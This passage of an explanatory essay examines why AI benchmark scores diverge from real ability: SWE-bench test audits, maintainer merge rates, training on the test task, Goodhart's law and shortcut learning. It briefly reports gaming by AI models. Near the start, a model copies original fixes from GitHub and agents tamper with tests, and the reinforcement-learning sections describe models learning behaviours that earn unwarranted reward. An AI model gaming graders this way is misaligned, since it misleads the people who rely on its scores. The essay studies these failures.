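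It could have done that by guessing well, since a model that follows a project's habits will sometimes choose the same name as the original developer. It could also have remembered the fix from training, or looked it up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that one leading model had copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. When they blocked its access to GitHub, only 237 of those results held up. (Agents can also tamper with the tests themselves, which is a different kind of failure.)

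### What maintainers would merge

Even a test that matches its issue perfectly is only a proxy for the maintainers' decision on a patch. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with maintainers' decisions. It asked four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models as they would in real life. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, except a few used in a separate check. The maintainers were not told whether a model or a person had written each patch.

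They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. Standards evidently differ between reviewers or change over time, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34%, for example, counts as reaching half the human level. After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points.

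Some of the rejections concerned style and the project's coding standards. In others, the patch broke something else or failed to fix the reported fault, so the tests had missed errors that any user would care about. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers, though METR cautions that such estimates are unstable because SWE-bench has few long tasks.

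The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewers' comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026. There is no good evidence that the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but that result was only weakly significant. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

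A more recent benchmark, *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026), supports the basic finding without relying on reviewers' subjective judgments. It has separate tests for requirements taken from real code reviews. Of 644 AI patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 broke the review requirements supplied with the task.

### Why the audits disagree about strict tests

METR's main calculation assumes that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR gave them 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI, in contrast, found unfair tests or descriptions in more than half of the items it audited.

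The two samples are very different. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and their issues weren't chosen for being ones a strong model kept failing. When an ordinary patch fails, it is most likely wrong. OpenAI looked only at items that o3 had failed repeatedly, where unfair tests should be more common. As models get better at fixing faults, they solve more of the fair items, so a larger share of their remaining failures comes from items that reject correct fixes. METR's maintainers also judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge, while OpenAI's engineers judged whether an item could reject some correct solution.

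Newer evidence fits this explanation. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), two AI models read the issue and tests for every item in Verified and flagged an item if both judged that a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. In a trial on items of known quality, they flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of Verified overall, but 85% of the items that none of the 30 leading submissions had solved and only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. A sample of persistent failures would therefore contain many bad tests, even though a small sample of all issues could easily contain few.

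Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of these may still have been wrong, because a looser test also lets through more wrong patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and many of those they inspected had missed a case related to the reported fault. The researchers therefore treat their corrected scores, which would add 33 to 60 items to each leading submission, as upper bounds.

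### Repairs and replacements

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of Pro's 731 items and discarded another 89. That is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, largely because the team also counted faults in the software that runs the tests. They left nearly all the tests alone and rewrote the instructions, which must now describe any behaviour that a hidden test checks. To check a rewritten item, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original version nor the fix, and kept the change only if that engineer's solution passed.

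In one item, the instructions had led models to report an application's name as "Sample.app" when the test expected "Sample", and no model had solved it. After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried solved it. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 items of the repaired benchmark. The models may have memorized some of the code fixes during training, since the fixes are older than the models. The benchmark also can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems.

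DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, uses no old fixes. Epoch AI reports that programmers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned, and that its tests check what the software does rather than how it is written. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that the original Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark and used an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct, but its figure for wrongly rejected solutions is consistent with the other audits. In June 2026, before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. The Decoder reports that this change alone raised OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76 and put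 it ahead of a Claude system that now had 73.

In all these benchmarks, the model is told what needs doing. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), the agent gets a project's code and has to find the faults as well as fix them. 杨 (2026) reports in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, a Chinese news article on the release, that the benchmark covers 4,100 past faults in 100 projects and that the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fixed 9.5% of them. The same model scores 96.9% on the repaired version of Pro. The scoring accounts for part of that difference, since an agent gets no points for finding a fault that isn't on the benchmark's list, and loses all its points for a project if it breaks something that worked. Even so, a company that wants an agent to look after its software without supervision would learn little from the 96.9%.

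Overly strict tests also appear in training data. SWE-Gym is a collection of similar tasks for training coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which AI agents wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. The audit concluded that the tests reject a correct fix in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. An agent trained against such tests can be penalised for a good solution and rewarded for reproducing the original developer's choices. Ding's *What the Specification Did Not Say* (2026) found a similar bias in evaluation, using another coding benchmark. Parts of tasks that depended on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that did not. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of the agents largely intact, but the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original projects' names.

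## How a score reaches the model, and what optimisation does to it

An agent trained on SWE-Gym learns directly from that collection's tests, including the faulty ones. A benchmark's own test set should not be used for training. Scoring a model on it does not change the model, but people act on the score, and their decisions shape the next version.

### Picking a version, picking a method

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They also try different settings, such as how strongly each example changes the model. If they keep the version that scores best on the test set, the test has helped determine the final model, even though no version was trained on any test items.

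Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 items, and each version would get 80% of all possible items of that kind right. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If these chance variations are independent, the best score will be about 82.4% on average, so a team that reports it will overstate that version's accuracy by about 2.4 points. Versions of one model tend to miss the same items, so the real overstatement is usually smaller. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, lists repeated queries of the same held-out data among the ways an evaluation can leak into a model. The usual precaution is to choose between versions on a separate validation set and save the test set for the end, but nobody can enforce that when the benchmark is public.

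Developers can choose training data in the same way, which affects what the model learns as well as its reported score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Training on the Test Task* that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixtures through extensive trials on benchmarks. In such trials, a team trains models on different mixtures and keeps the mixture that produces the best scores. If the benchmarks are exams, a mixture with more exam-like text will probably produce the best scores, and the full-size model is then trained on it.

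A whole field also selects methods by their benchmark scores. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the benchmark is the only mechanism that moderates an otherwise "anything goes" approach to research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) connects two turning points in AI to benchmark results. In 1987, DARPA's first speech benchmark showed that the leading AI systems couldn't beat simple statistical methods, which helped to bring on a long decline in AI funding. The 2012 ImageNet result helped to establish neural networks, which researchers have built on ever since. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warns that a research community may gradually overfit to a benchmark by building models that exploit quirks in its data. This can happen without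 any team doing anything wrong. If a thousand teams each try one idea and everyone copies the ideas that raised the score, the field has used the test set a thousand times to choose its methods.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the phrase "training on the test task" for any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation during training, short of training on the test items. For example, Qwen's developers included instructions and answers in the pretraining data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The researchers don't regard this as cheating and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

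To find out how much such practice matters, they tested 56 base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but not the later stages that produce a chatbot. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. One test was GSM8K, and the other was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

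A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is the amount of computation used in pretraining. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing when log C reaches c, and α is the rate at which it rises from there. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report practices of this kind, and 0 for older models. So θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy at equal computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

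The researchers next trained every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards θ was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved greatly, some of them from chance level, while the newer ones had gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar material.

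Two further experiments make it less likely that the newer models really were better and the extra practice just hid it. In the first, the researchers gave practice to copies of the older models only. The copies pulled ahead of the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and giving both groups practice closed the gap again. In the second, the researchers changed the question format. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks with four possible answers per question, normally use "cloze" scoring, which selects the answer the model rates as the most likely continuation, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage under cloze scoring, but they gained one about as large as on MMLU when the researchers listed the four options as MMLU does. On MMLU itself, cloze scoring made the advantage disappear. Memorised MMLU answers can't explain this pattern. The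 newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

For someone who wants a model with medical knowledge, most of those 7 points on MMLU raise S but not T. The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to interpret, because practising hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can also teach a model mathematics. The study shows that the older models could catch up with the same practice, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain would carry over to doing a household's accounts.

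Unequal practice distorted comparisons between models in any case. When all models received the same practice, their places in the GSM8K ranking changed by 7.7 on average, and one model moved 21 places. The apparent progress since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Practice also reduced the pretraining needed for "emergence", the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. Older models had risen above guessing on MMLU only at around 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at 6 × 10²⁰, about one seventeenth as many. Some of the smaller models evidently contained relevant knowledge but couldn't yet use it in this format.

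These models are now old, but later work has extended the finding. Benchmarks often rank models in contradictory ways, even when they aim at similar skills. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report that rankings agree better when every model is fine-tuned on the same practice data before the test, and they recommend this as the default. It requires computing time, suitable practice data and permission to fine-tune the models. Outside evaluators often lack that permission for commercial models.

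*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning on a benchmark's official training examples with models trained directly on its test items. The two groups scored nearly the same on the benchmark, but the models struggled when the researchers changed the kind of problem, its difficulty or the facts it assumed. In ordinary machine learning, such close scores would suggest that the first group had learned skills that carry over to new problems. These results suggest instead that training on similar items can raise a benchmark score nearly as much as training on the test items, while helping much less elsewhere.

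### From grader to reward

Reinforcement learning connects scoring to training most directly, because the grader's scores determine which behaviour becomes more likely. Since 2025, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The State Of LLMs 2025* explains that in this method a fixed procedure can label an answer as correct, as in mathematics and code. Benchmarks also need answers that can be checked this way. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that this leaves benchmarks open to such training almost by construction, and that teams inevitably build training environments close to them. An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a website or a software project. Like an agent benchmark, it contains tasks that each have a prompt and a grader.

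Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people from AI developers and from companies that build environments. They describe typical tasks as similar to SWE-bench Verified, and list reinforcement learning and benchmarking as two uses of the same product. An employee of one supplier said requests for training were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Prime Intellect, a company that pays outsiders to build environments, has asked for some based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher thought the best people to write training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". The overlap also attracts investors. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that Bespoke Labs, which builds environments for both training and testing, has backing from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

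The usual way of making coding tasks shows how closely training tasks can resemble a benchmark. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the makers of SWE-rebench turned 450,000 GitHub pull requests into 21,336 tasks. An automatic process kept a pull request only if its tests could grade a patch in the same way as SWE-bench's. Kourabi and Patel expect the large developers to do something similar, and report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. One reason to copy a benchmark's form rather than its items is the number of tasks that training needs. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* notes that agent benchmarks typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, far too few for training.

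Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, thinks developers build these environments to raise particular scores. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that teams want good results on release day and "take inspiration from the evals" when they choose what to train on. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. He presents this as a likely explanation for why models do better on tests than in real work, and relies partly on what he hears about other companies. There is also an innocent reason for training tasks to resemble benchmarks. Customers pay for working code, so benchmark writers and developers both want tasks about fixing code. The interviews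 and the reporting establish that training tasks and benchmarks often share a form, but not how much of that is deliberate.

Checking training data for copied benchmark items doesn't rule out training towards the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning. This is a careful test for contamination, but a developer could pass it and still train only on tasks of the benchmark's kind, with the same kind of grader.

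### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people use it to control something. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any measure that somebody optimises. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the pattern can break down.

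- **Regressional:** picking on an imperfect proxy also picks on its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is likely to be good, but unlikely to be the best.
- **Extremal:** the proxy works in the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage breaks down in the worst storms.
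- **Causal:** someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't pass through the goal. A teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, and nobody learns anything.
- **Adversarial:** other people respond to the measure with goals of their own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The objection is reasonable because, in the simplest case, the relationship between the proxy and the goal doesn't collapse.

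### The best of a hundred

Suppose a team has many candidate models, and each one's score is its true performance plus an error:

$$S = T + e$$

We measure everything from the average candidate, and let T and e be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The team sees only S. Because T and e have the same distribution, a high score is equally likely to owe its height to either, so they have the same expected value once we know S. They also add up to S, which gives

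$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S] = \mathbb{E}[e \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2}S$$

Variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The best score among 100 candidates therefore averages 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55, and that candidate's expected T is half as much, about 1.77. If the team could see T directly, the T of its choice would average 2.51. Selecting by score therefore gets the team 71% of the possible improvement on average, and the expected winning score is twice the improvement the team can expect.

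With 10,000 candidates, the winning score averages 5.45 and its expected T is 2.72, so T has grown along with the exaggeration. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, since a team that knows the size of the errors can use Bayes' rule and expect T to be only half the observed score. Halving every score corrects the forecast but doesn't change which candidate wins.

### When more selection buys nothing

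The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Keep T as before, but suppose the score is exact except for one candidate in a thousand, which has a flaw that raises its score 10 points above T. With 100 candidates, the pool probably contains no flawed one, and the winner's expected T is about 2.3. With 10,000, there will be about ten flawed candidates and one of them will win, so the larger search lowers the winner's expected T to about 1.5.

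If the search continues to a million candidates, there will be about a thousand flawed ones, and the best of those has an expected T of about 3.2. T recovers because no error exceeds 10 points, so the flawed candidates end up competing on merit. But if there is always a rarer flaw worth even more, the recovery may never come. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when that happens. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For their theorem on selection, T and e must be independent, T must have a finite mean, and two more conditions must hold:

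$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{\Pr(e_1+e_2>x)}{\Pr(e>x)}=2, \qquad \lim_{x\to\infty}\frac{x^p\,\Pr(T>x)}{\Pr(e>x)}=0 \ \text{ for some } p>1$$

The first is a slightly stronger version of heavy-tailedness. It means that when two independent errors, e₁ and e₂, have a very large sum, this is almost always because one of them is very large. The second requires very large values of T to be much rarer than very large errors. If a team then accepts only candidates that score at least x,

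$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[T \mid S \ge x] = \mathbb{E}[T]$$

As the required score rises, the average T of the accepted candidates falls back to that of a candidate picked at random. An enormous score could come from an enormous T, an enormous error, or a fairly large T combined with a fairly large error. Under these conditions, by far the most likely cause is an enormous error, which carries no information about T because the two are independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that whether too much optimisation is useless for the goal (weak Goodhart) or harmful to it (strong Goodhart) depends on the tail of the error.

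Kwa and colleagues focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer and then grades the model's answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can't be relied on if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time but occasionally produce an answer that receives an enormous reward by mistake. Its average reward would then be very high and its penalty very small, with no gain in T.

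The proof shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. When the researchers examined two open reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. The theorem also doesn't literally apply to a benchmark score between 0 and 100%, because the errors in such a score can't be unlimited. The example with the 10-point flaw is closer to a benchmark score, and T also fell in that example, over a range of selection that a team might attempt.

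Light-tailed errors can still be unsafe if they depend on T. If they are independent of T, the theory predicts that T will keep rising. Yet Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which T fell as optimisation against a reward model went on, and they suspect that the errors there depended on T. Suppose, for example, that the score is exact for candidates with T above 1 or below −1, but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre ones in between. The score is right on average at every level of T, but the very highest scores will still come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, so very strict selection yields a T no higher than 1.

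### Lucky errors and trained errors

In all of these calculations, the candidates and their errors exist before anyone looks at the scores, so selection can only pick among existing errors. If the winner's error comes from luck with particular items, most of its extra points will vanish when the team tests it on fresh items of the same kind.

Training can create the error, because each round of reinforcement learning changes the model in the direction of higher reward and the next round starts from the changed model. A behaviour that earns unwarranted reward can be rare at first and then become normal, including in combinations that no amount of sampling from the original model would have produced. Fresh items won't expose it if the same grader marks them, because it works on all items of that kind. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this error is usually causal, not regressional. The practice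 with multiple-choice questions is a mild case. It raised MMLU scores on questions the models had never seen, but not because the models knew more.

Selection can also preserve an error if one candidate happens to have learned a bad rule. But a team that compares 20 checkpoints has only 20 chances of finding such a rule, whereas reinforcement learning may grade millions of attempts and builds on whatever succeeds.

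### How far to push a good proxy

Optimising a benchmark score can still improve performance on the task. If S and T are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the candidate with the highest S out of 100 has an expected T of 2.51ρ standard deviations above average. Even with a correlation of 0.3, that is about 0.75 standard deviations better than the expected result of picking at random. Most development consists of modest steps like this. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier made mistakes, but choosing by its ratings still helped until the number of candidates reached about 400.

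The reply fails if the correlation disappears among the candidates being compared. Height may predict basketball ability in the general population but be little use to a coach choosing from a squad in which everyone is over two metres tall. The reply also fails if large errors are more common than large differences in T, or if training can raise the score more easily in some way other than improving T. A model or a team with limited resources may then give up some T to get more S.

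The turning point is hard to predict. Cobbe and colleagues could find theirs because GSM8K has stored answers to check the verifier's choices against. When developers optimise the benchmark score itself, the score keeps rising past any such point, and they will notice they have passed it only if they measure T another way.

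## Shortcuts: when the test cannot tell two rules apart

When a team measures the real task another way, it sometimes finds that a model with an excellent benchmark score does that task badly. One common cause is that two different rules get about the same score on the benchmark, and the model has learned the one nobody intended.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Likewise, if several learned rules earn the same benchmark score, the score gives no reason to choose between them. A shortcut is a learned rule that scores well without doing the intended task.

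Shortcuts are easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model has learned details of its particular training examples, so it does well on those and badly on the new ones in a held-out test set. A shortcut works on the held-out items too. Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so any pattern that runs through the collection ends up in both.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when location no longer matched shape. It had learned to classify the objects by location, and nothing in the training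 pictures indicated that people cared about shape instead.

### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Grass is the background in 95% of the cow photographs and 5% of the camel photographs, and sand is the background in the rest. A model that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 950 right. Another model uses the animal's shape and is right 93% of the time on any background, so it gets 930 right and scores two percentage points lower.

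If 95% of the cows instead stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the shape rule still scores 93%, but the background rule falls to 5%. Anyone who knows that a model relies on the background can also make it miss a cow by photographing the cow on a beach.

As with the word problems about clips, more items from the same source would not help, because the result depends on the share of animals that stand on unusual ground. If that share were 10% instead of 5%, the background rule would score 90%, three points below the other rule. Whoever collects the photographs influences which rule scores higher, probably without meaning to.

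If the shape rule also scored 95%, the two rules would tie. D'Amour and colleagues separate these cases because they lead to different failures. When a shortcut scores higher than the intended rule, models trained the same way should tend to learn it and show the same fault. When the rules tie, which one a model learns can depend on chance differences in training, so models with equal scores can fail in different ways.

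### The founding results, 2018 to 2020

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar shortcut in medicine. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a model could use signs of where an image was taken to help predict its label. A neural network trained on images from both places was tested on new images from the same two places. It rated a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it 93.1% of the time, an AUC of 0.931. On images from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

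Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. The hospital was easy to identify from an image, since a network trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Within a single hospital, where identifying the source doesn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

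This shows that the shortcut was available and would have improved the network's predictions, but not that the network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but split the cases differently between the two hospitals. When the rate at one hospital was about ten times the rate at the other, the network did better on new images from those hospitals than a network trained on equal rates, but the advantage did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the exact size of the drop there is uncertain.

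In language, the best-known case is natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true, might be true or cannot be true given the first. To build the SNLI and MultiNLI benchmarks, researchers showed crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write a second sentence for each of the three answers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the second sentences alone. It classified 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly. Always giving the most common answer would score about 35%.

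The workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negative word such as "nobody", and a safe inference by replacing "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits match the official instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a safe inference from two dogs running through a field.

Gururangan and colleagues then compared how three leading models, which saw both sentences, scored on items the simple classifier had got right and on items it had got wrong. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The difference suggests that the models relied on the same cues, though the second group may also be harder in other ways. Deleting the easy items would not fully fix the problem, because removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word mostly indicate one of the other two answers.

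D'Amour and colleagues studied ties, and their simplest example comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But each early case infects three people in one version and 1.4 in the other. By the standard equations, about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first version and under 5% in the second.

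Neural networks can be underspecified in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image model on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the model's starting values. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

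The seed also affected how much language models relied on gender. The researchers trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are, and all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the benchmark. They measured whether each model treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Someone choosing a model by its benchmark score could not have told how much it relied on gender.

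Geirhos and colleagues collected many such results and argued that apparently unrelated failures were all cases of shortcut learning. They did not expect more data alone to solve the problem, since most cows in a larger collection of photographs would still be on grass.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Gururangan and colleagues' experiment is a partial-input test, in which researchers hide something that a model should need and see how well it does without it. For a multiple-choice benchmark, they can hide the question and leave only the options.

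Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They then tested it on options from items outside its fine-tuning data:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 87% |
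| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro added wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo to make MMLU harder. This lowered the score for random guessing by 15 points, but the options-only score rose slightly, perhaps because machine-written wrong answers have something in common. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, also had a higher options-only score than the original, at 93%.

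Using a language model to write inference items doesn't remove the old cues either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a simple classifier trained on only the second sentence of each SNLI item scored 64% on SNLI's test items and 82% on items written by GPT-4.

Larger models can often pick the right answer from the options alone, without special training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, showing them only the options. All 12 did well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test where guessing would give about 25%.

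A model might also recognise the options from its training data. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in *Does Question Really Matter?* and concluded that this contamination is the main cause. When they trained Llama 2 on MMLU's test items from 15 subjects, its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% in 15 others. This shows that contamination can produce the effect, but not that it usually does. Chandak and colleagues found high scores on items held out from fine-tuning, and also with much smaller models, which suggests that the options contain real patterns, so both causes probably contribute.

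### Image questions without the image

The same test works on questions about pictures. According to *MMGist* (2026), models that saw only the text answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers expert knowledge. Some questions are worded so that only one answer is plausible, and others can be answered from general knowledge, such as what the rabbit in a food web eats.

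A higher rate of correct answers without the image is not always stronger evidence of a shortcut, because some of those answers may be lucky guesses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. If five models guessed randomly and independently, at least one would be right on 76% of four-option questions. About 40% of the questions were open-ended, which makes lucky guesses rarer, but the 46% still can't be read as the share of questions answerable from the text alone.

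A model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it has it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60% without them. The model that scored 94% therefore gained at least 34 points from the images.

Benchmark creators can write image questions with few such clues. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% without the images. Some creators now check for the problem before release. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish benchmark of image questions and includes one test with the image removed and another with the question removed.

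### Whether a model uses the shortcut

The main objection to partial-input tests is that a shortcut in an item doesn't prove that a model uses it. A student who could guess an answer from the options may still read the question and work it out. Chandak and colleagues accept that this objection applies to their own results.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may even be using the ability that the benchmark is meant to test. Balepur and colleagues found that models often tried to infer the missing question in their written reasoning. When a model using this method chose the right answer on ARC, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined an answer, so the researchers treat it as tentative evidence.

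*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a tool. Three models try to answer each item from its options alone, then guess the question. The tool flags an item only if they choose the right answer but the question they guessed doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the items without the question, but the tool flagged only 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, it flagged between 4% and 23%. These figures may be too low, because a model that had memorised an item could reproduce its question as well as its answer, so the tool would not flag it. The tool also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online.

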